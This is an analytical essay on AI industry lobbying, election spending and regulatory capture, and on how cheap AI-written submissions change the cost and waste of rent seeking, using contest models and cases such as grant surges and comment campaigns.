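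The MONITOR Act would raise the costs of testing, documentation, specialist staff and waiting. In a hypothetical market, five labs already sell one advanced model each, and approval costs $20 million a model. A sixth developer has found a cheaper way to train a model but expects a profit of only $15 million before the cost of approval, so the requirement keeps it out. The five labs pay $100 million in total for approval, so they gain from the law only if competition from the sixth would have cost them more. If its lower prices would have cut each lab's profit by $30 million, each lab gains $10 million, and their customers miss out on the lower prices.

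The sixth developer is an unusual case, however, because most small AI companies build products on other companies' models. They would not need approval unless the law treated an adapted model as a new one. For a company that spends $1 billion to train a model, the $20 million cost of approval adds only 2%. The danger to competition is greater if training becomes much cheaper while the law's definition of an advanced model stays the same, because the requirement would then cover companies for which $20 million is a large expense. It is also greater for developers who give their models away, since they have little revenue to cover the cost.

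Waiting for review also affects competition. A two-month review of a model that would earn $500 million a year costs its developer about $83 million in delayed sales, four times as much as the tests. Successful labs lose the most in dollars, but an established lab can keep selling its previous model during the review, while a newcomer with nothing else to sell may run out of money.

Each side's spending on this bill is hard to estimate because companies list the bills they lobbied on but report only a single total for the quarter, and they don't have to state which side they took. Election spending by two rival networks gives a rough idea of the resources behind each position, although neither network spent it on the MONITOR Act in particular. Public First wants stronger safeguards, while Leading the Future wants light regulation. Leading the Future's backers have another reason to dislike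 all three federal proposals, since none would override stronger state laws.

### More lobbyists than money

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That was up slightly from the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported for a year earlier. The 2026 figure includes lobbying on subjects such as privacy and taxes as well as AI.

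Spending by the AI specialists is growing much faster. POGO, a group that investigates government, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year before.

The $7.5 million is probably too high. It implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) total only $4.4 million ($1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI). POGO may have double-counted, as LegiList avoids doing, by adding the fees that outside lobbying firms reported to company totals that already included them. If POGO's third-quarter figure is too high by the same proportion, the three spent about $5.4 million. For comparison, Google's parent company, Alphabet,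 spent $5.3 million in the second quarter and Microsoft about $3 million, according to Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics.

*Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), counted 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI issues at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

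Most of these people presumably spent little of their time on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That is less than 5% of the $2.8 billion in fees that LegiList counts for lobbying firms. A hospital's lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a filing counts as much in the 3,570 as someone who worked on nothing else. Tanglis and O'Grady also miss some lobbying, such as when a company wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centres.

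Even perfect totals of lobbying spending would not show how much of it is rent seeking, because a client reports one sum for different kinds of lobbying. In one meeting, a lobbyist might explain to a senator's staff how model testing works, ask them to remove a clause that would ban the client's product, and suggest a standard that the client's main rival can't meet. The explanation may improve the law, the request to remove the clause is self-defence, and only the suggested standard is a clear attempt to win a rent.

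### Twenty million dollars for one seat

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Meta also committed $65 million to state elections (The Decoder, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*).

Public First's money is harder to trace than Leading the Future's because its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Most of the other $60 million came from donors the public can't identify. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in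 fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026).

Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. But a restricted gift can free up other donations for elections. The nonprofit has given at least $12.75 million to the network's committee for Democratic candidates, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

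The two networks' biggest fight was over the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of their primary spending, while Fortune (2026) puts spending by the two AI camps at $27 million.

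Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both AI companies on election night that he would not take his cues from them. It is unclear what either network gained from its spending. Voters would probably have faced much the same choice if both had spent half as much.

One House vote out of 435 can't be worth $20 million to an industry, so the spending makes more sense as a threat to other politicians. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a network funded by cryptocurrency companies that spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies and punish critics. If a few expensive defeats persuade hundreds of legislators not to propose strict rules, the industry spends little per legislator. The threat also gave Public First a reason to spend so much supporting Bores, since a win would have shown that it was empty.

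The threat looked weaker after November. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with results, although most of the money on the losing side came from crypto. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

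Leading the Future did much better in the primaries, where 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won by the time of an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. This is weak evidence that the money helped, because many of them were likely to win anyway. Sledge calculated that just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general elections. Giving to safe candidates fits the finding of Ansolabehere and his co-authors that donors mostly support politicians who already agree with them, though it may also buy some goodwill.

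A donor could still consider the money well spent. If a national override saved the industry $1 billion a year for five years, Leading the Future's $80.8 million would pay for itself by raising the chance of an override by 1.6 percentage points. Nobody could detect a change that small in a single election.

### Who is seeking the rent?

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing of the most advanced models, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, had already argued that the companies did not need to capture the rules because they wrote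 the rules themselves. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle quotes, said, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

The critics have a good argument that a law requiring safety tests may give a lab an advantage even if its managers believe everything they say about safety. A lab that already spends $20 million on testing each model pays nothing extra under a law that requires those tests, while a rival that tests less has to spend more. If the lab helps to write the law, it will naturally recommend what it already does.

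But if the simplest version of the capture charge were right, all the leading labs would want regulation, and not all of them have put money behind it. OpenAI can afford tests and lawyers as easily as Anthropic can, yet its president has helped fund the campaign for lighter rules. Amodei's plan also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That wait would most affect the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so it is poorly suited to holding back small rivals. Anthropic may still be rent seeking. It may expect to meet the rules more cheaply than OpenAI, or it may accept a delay that also slows its closest competitors.

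Developers and safety advocates say AI should be regulated because it endangers the public. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many advocates consider the lobbying against rules the real abuse. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, accuses the industry of trying to "buy the referees". Tanglis and O'Grady say the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation.

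Their count of lobbyists doesn't show that, because most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them, and the count includes people who lobbied for regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that advocates AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the $80 million that Public First Action says it raised.

Whether opposition to a safety rule is rent seeking depends on how the harm the rule would prevent compares with its cost. Suppose a rule would cost developers $100 million a year. If it would prevent $500 million of harm to other people, developers who block it save $100 million by leaving others $500 million worse off, and their lobbying is rent seeking. If it would prevent only $20 million of harm, blocking it leaves society $80 million better off. The developers would have the same reason to lobby in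 both cases, and their lobbying disclosures could be identical.

People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe will therefore see Leading the Future as the rent seeker, and people who think the danger is exaggerated will suspect Anthropic. Knowing what each company asked for would help more than knowing what it spent. For example, exempting small developers from a testing law would remove much of the advantage the law gives to large ones, so a large lab that lobbied for the exemption would be harder to accuse of capture. But a lab's position on the exemption would not settle the matter, because a small developer's model could be just as dangerous, so a lab might be right to oppose the exemption.

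## How AI changes the cost of seeking rents

Rent seekers pay for legal work, studies and letters, much of which AI can now produce for a fraction of the old price. In Tullock's model, contestants respond to cheaper effort by buying more of it, so the lower price does not necessarily reduce the waste from competing for a privilege.

### Cheaper effort, same spending

Suppose contestant i produces eᵢ units of effort, such as pages of argument, at a cost of c dollars each. With r = 1, its expected profit is

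V × eᵢ / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) − c × eᵢ

and in equilibrium each of n identical contestants produces

e = (n − 1)V / (n²c)

Each contestant's spending is c times this amount, or (n − 1)V/n², which does not depend on c. Two rivals for a $100 million prize therefore spend $25 million each whatever a page costs. Each writes 250,000 pages at $100 a page and 2.5 million at $10, with an even chance of winning in both cases. If both kept to 250,000 pages at the lower price, they would save $45 million in total, but each would then have a reason to write more, because one more page would cost $10 and add $100 to the writer's expected prize.

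This result assumes that every page costs the same as the last. Frankel and Kartik note that if total cost instead rises with effort to the power γ, the dissipation rate is (1/γ)(n − 1)/n. A human team's costs probably rise this way, because few people know an issue well. With γ = 2, two rivals use up 25% of the prize. If AI lets them produce the thousandth page as cheaply as the first, γ falls to 1 and they use up 50%. AI could therefore increase spending as well as output.

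*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models a contest in which each attempt has a cost and an uncertain quality, and the contestant with the best result wins. Suppose two firms draft proposals for the $100 million prize at $100,000 a draft. In equilibrium, each firm keeps drafting until it has a proposal in the top 0.2% of what it could produce, which takes 500 drafts on average. If a draft costs only $10,000, each firm keeps going until it has one in the top 0.02%, which takes an average of 5,000 drafts. Either way, the two firms together spend an average of $100 million, twice as much as in Tullock's lottery. On average, they keep part of the rent only if something limits the number of attempts. If each firm could write at most ten drafts at $10,000 a draft, they would spend at most $200,000 in total.

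### When only one side has the tool

If one of Tullock's two rivals pays a quarter as much as the other per unit of effort, it produces four times as much effort and wins 80% of the time. Each rival spends $16 million, so total spending falls from $50 million to $32 million, much as it does when the stakes are unequal.

The saving is unlikely to last. The tool raises the first firm's expected profit from $25 million to $64 million and cuts its rival's from $25 million to $4 million, so the rival would gain $21 million by getting the same tool. Once both firms have it, each produces four times as much as it did originally, total spending returns to $50 million, and neither is better off than before. A company that sells the tool could charge each of them up to $21 million for it.

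### Small prizes become worth a fight

AI also makes it cheaper to enter a contest because it can find a programme, read the rules and prepare a first application. The application mills similarly lowered the cost of entering the cellular lotteries.

If entering the contest costs F and r is 1, contestants keep entering until the profit each expects before paying F, V/n², falls to F, so n is about √(V/F). Total spending on lobbying and entry then equals the prize, as in the earlier example with ten contestants. If F falls from $1 million to $10,000, the number of contestants for a $100 million prize rises from 10 to 100, but the total waste is still $100 million.

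When entry costs fall, waste can rise sharply for smaller prizes. Two rivals each expect a profit of a quarter of the prize before entry costs, so both enter only if the prize is worth at least four times the entry cost. At an entry cost of $1 million, a prize below $4 million attracts one applicant at most. At $10,000, two rivals will compete for anything worth $40,000 or more.

| Prize | Contestants and waste if entry costs $1 million | Contestants and waste if entry costs $10,000 |
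|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 contestants, $100 million | 100 contestants, $100 million |
| $2 million | 1 contestant, $1 million | 14 contestants, almost $2 million |
| $500,000 | None, $0 | 7 contestants, almost $500,000 |

If a government has a thousand privileges worth $500,000 each, waste could therefore rise from zero to almost $500 million. This is an upper estimate, because many people don't enter such contests even when it would pay, as happened with the cellular lotteries. Still, AI may do more harm in contests over obscure grants and exemptions than in the big lobbying contests, which were already worth entering.

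### Somebody has to read it

The contest models also leave out the cost of officials' time spent reading submissions. Suppose a study costs $5,000 to write and takes $100 of an official's time to read. Two firms that together spend $50 million competing for a privilege submit 10,000 studies, which cost $1 million to read. If AI cuts the cost of writing a study to $500 and the firms still spend $50 million, they submit 100,000 studies, which cost $10 million to read. Total waste rises from $51 million to $60 million.

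Neither firm has any reason to consider how much reading it creates for others. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) finds the same problem in markets for creative work, where people who add AI-made items ignore the extra searching they cause for everyone else.

If writing became a hundred times cheaper, reading everything would cost as much as the prize is worth. Officials would start skimming long before costs reached that point, and the outcome would depend more on luck. In Tullock's formula, that means a lower r, which reduces the firms' spending, but skimming also makes officials less likely to notice a good study.

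### Comments to regulators

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Agency staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments.

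The Sierra Club press release *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) treats this as an AI campaign, but CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI for it. Five replies are also far too few to show what share of the comments was fake. The consultant said in a sponsored article that the emails "made a massive difference", but he had a strong incentive to say so. If he was right, the campaign was worth much more to sellers of gas heaters than it cost. The agency had estimated that the rules would save $25 billion in health costs and about 2,500 lives.

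Fake comments don't require a language model. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on net neutrality, largely from a bot scheme. It also reports that comments published on the main federal website rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–15 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–25. That growth began well before chatbots, and a few proposals that attracted organized campaigns account for much of the total.

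Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov without writing more comments. Anyone submitting a comment with an attachment could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to over a million, as they report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000.

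American law requires federal agencies to address the arguments in the comments they receive, but not to consider the number of comments. A hundred different technical objections could therefore take more of an agency's time than 100,000 copies of one letter. AI's larger effect may come from long, competent comments that are hard to dismiss, and counting comments won't detect that effect.

### Applications and claims

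The evidence that AI is causing a surge is stronger for research grants. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round (NIH 2025). Few did so, but NIH now accepts no more than six a year from each investigator. It also rejects applications that AI has substantially written.

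Applications for the European Research Council's early-career grants rose by 60% in the latest round, to 7,710, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). The council will fund 373 of them. Its president says language models make proposals much faster to write, but Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) notes that the council had also opened the scheme to people up to ten years past their doctorate, instead of seven. Applications for its grants to established researchers rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026. That change in eligibility can't explain this second rise, though AI is only one possible cause.

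Applicants can waste less in total even when they submit more applications. Suppose a proposal used to take €20,000 worth of a researcher's time and AI has halved that. Applicants would have spent about €96 million worth of time in the previous round and €77 million in this one. The reviewers, however, have 60% more proposals to read.

*CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million of the year before. The agency blamed social media influencers and firms that charge people to repair their credit records. AI would make such complaints easier to write, but the figures don't show how many people used it.

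Effort can lose its value as a signal when AI makes writing easy. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Before language models arrived, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications, but afterwards they were not. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, describes a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on the same site. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%, while the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%.

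These workers are competing to do useful work, so they are not rent seekers, but a regulator who judges firms by their submissions faces the same problem. If AI helps weak writers most, it shrinks the cost advantage of more able people. That advantage is σ in Frankel and Kartik's formula for the wasted share, β/(β + σ). With β = 1, a fall in σ from 1 to 0.25 raises the wasted share from 50% to 80%, unless the regulator stops relying on the signal, as the employers did.

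### Drafting and tracking bills

In 2023 two early pieces forecast that AI would do much of a lobbyist's work. In *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, Nay asked GPT-3.5 whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% for always answering "no". The model also drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. In one letter, a drug company supported a bill to let the government negotiate drug prices, though it is not obvious how this would serve the company's interests.

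Sanders and Schneier's *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) focused on microlegislation, small changes to a bill that benefit a narrow interest. For instance, a 2013 Massachusetts bill to protect pupils' data came from Microsoft lobbyists who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. They expected AI to generate many possible amendments, estimate which would be worth most and plan how to pass them. This would let lobbyists work in many states at once, including on changes too small to justify a human team.

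Language models have become much better since then, so GPT-3.5's narrow margin is a poor guide to what lobbyists can do now. Companies such as CiviClick sell AI that personalizes messages to officials, so at least part of the forecast has come true. It is much harder to tell whether anyone uses AI to generate profitable amendments, partly because such an amendment works best when nobody notices it. Recorded federal lobbying grew by 16% in 2025, which fits the prediction that cheaper work doesn't reduce spending, but erratic trade policy alone could explain the rise.

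Sanders and Schneier also thought that AI could not supply money or access to legislators. If every client can get an excellent brief for a few dollars, having one is no longer an advantage. Rivals would then spend more on hiring former officials who can get a meeting. AI may therefore make the few lobbyists with access richer, and a larger share of lobbying spending would be a transfer to them.

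### A model that leaves out the contest

*AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (Zhang 2025) models how AI affects rent seeking, but its assumptions largely determine its result. In the model, AI makes information more transparent by a fixed amount g each period, and each unit of average rent seeking makes it less transparent by an amount d. In a steady state the two effects must cancel, so average rent seeking must equal g/d. This amount doesn't depend on the profit from rent seeking, its cost, or the tax on it that Zhang proposes.

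The formula also implies that the more AI increases transparency, the more rent seeking there will be, while Zhang suggests that there may be less. The model does not specify how much people gain from AI-enabled manipulation. Without that extra gain, its steady state is unstable, because a little more transparency makes rent seeking less profitable, so people do less of it, and transparency keeps rising to its maximum.

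The model has no fixed prize and no rivals whose efforts offset one another, so it cannot produce a dissipation rate. It simulates fake content on social media and may be useful for understanding manipulation there, but it is of little use for understanding competition for licences or subsidies.

### When AI works against rent seekers

AI can also help the people who pay for rents. Nay suggests that cheaper lobbying could benefit non-profits and individual citizens most, since they have the least money to spend. But cheaper writing does not remove free riding. Suppose the ten million buyers each stand to lose $9.50, and the seller has $90 million at stake. If AI cut the buyers' costs a thousandfold and left the seller's unchanged, the buyers would still win only about once in 9,500 contests with r = 1. A tool that helped a consumer group find members and collect a dollar from each would probably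 do more good than one that wrote the group's letters.

People also comment for reasons other than money, and more of them may comment if doing so takes a minute instead of an hour. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages because earlier research suggested they were unlikely to be substantive. Individuals wrote about 80% of the excluded comments. AI could help these individuals explain how a rule would affect them in terms an agency can use.

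Easier participation does not always help the public. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that automatically sends a person's objection to every housing project under review. The people who would live in those homes usually don't know it yet, so they are unlikely to use a similar service to support the projects.

AI may do the most good by exposing hidden transfers. A newspaper can use the same tool as a lobbyist to find which companies a bill affects. One journalist's search can inform millions of people without each of them having to search. If Tullock was right that voters punish open giveaways, a clause that benefits one company becomes riskier once anyone can find it in minutes. But people may still ignore a subsidy that costs each of them $4 a year.

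AI may also undercut businesses that profit from complicated rules. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* gives the example of German tax consultants. If AI can prepare a return for almost nothing, the consultants lose income and have less to spend on lobbying against simpler taxes. The article predicts that they will seek a law in response that makes AI-prepared returns invalid without a human professional's signature.

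Taxpayers complain about the complexity of the tax code because they have to deal with it. If software prepares their returns cheaply, legislators can add special deductions with less resistance, and the rents in the tax code may grow even as tax consultants' rents disappear.

### Fees, limits and automated readers

A fee is especially effective at reducing waste when effort is cheap. In the earlier example, AI cut the cost of a study from $5,000 to $500. If the government charges $4,500 for each study submitted, the firms again submit 10,000 and pay $50 million in total, but $45 million of it goes to the treasury. Writing the studies uses up $5 million and reading them another $1 million, for a total of $6 million, compared with $51 million before AI.

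Charging a fee works only if firms can't avoid it. They might move their spending to private meetings and campaign contributions. A fee would also keep out people with small stakes, so it suits applicants for a valuable licence much better than citizens commenting on a rule.

NIH's limit of six applications per investigator reduces how much reviewers have to read without charging applicants a fee, but it doesn't limit the effort that goes into applying. An investigator can have AI draft 40 proposals and submit the best six.

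Identity checks can catch someone who uses another person's name, but not a firm that writes letters for real people who agree to send them. After the vote on gas heaters, Southern California's agency considered requiring human verification. Planning Magazine quotes a Sierra Club adviser who fears that such barriers will discourage genuine participants. Asking for a postcode is less intrusive, but software can supply one. A California bill, SB 1159, would let agencies ignore feedback generated by AI, although they would first have to recognize it. The bill could also exclude a good argument from someone who needed help writing it.

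Automated review can lower the cost of reading. If AI cut that cost by the same factor as the cost of writing, 100,000 studies would again cost $1 million to read. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by issue and flag near-duplicates from a single source. That seems fairly safe, because a person still judges the arguments.

Letting AI judge applications is riskier. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six small open-weight models on 2,267 British grant applications. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the best model's average agreement with individual members of the funding panels was 0.14, compared with 0.38 among the members themselves. Yusuf concluded that such scores might help identify the weakest proposals but could not replace the panels. Larger models may do better, though applicants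 would learn to write for whichever model reads their work.

Applicants may object to even a limited role for AI. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had eliminated half the applications in a British cybersecurity funding round before any person read them. After a backlash, the organizers agreed to reassess them all, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

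Human reviewers may be using AI anyway. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) points out that the technology that helps authors polish their submissions also makes it easier for reviewers to avoid the work of reviewing. NIH forbids its reviewers to use AI for their critiques (NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025)). The ban guards against this problem, but it means that reading applications still takes a lot of work while writing them takes less.

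Regulators also face a legal risk. Former federal officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. Broughel argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that without better incentives, AI may make agencies' justifications look better without improving their decisions. An agency could use AI to reply to every AI-written objection without learning anything from the exchange.

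Officials could instead rely on evidence that is harder to fake. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) study an employer who sees applicants' records as well as reports that some applicants can manipulate more easily than others. As those differences grow, the employer's best rule moves toward choosing on records alone. A regulator that followed this rule would favour firms with a long history, which would give existing firms another advantage over new ones. Qian and Yu's solution is to accept applicants with strong records directly and judge some of the others on their reports. A licensing agency could similarly reserve its slow, careful reading for newcomers.
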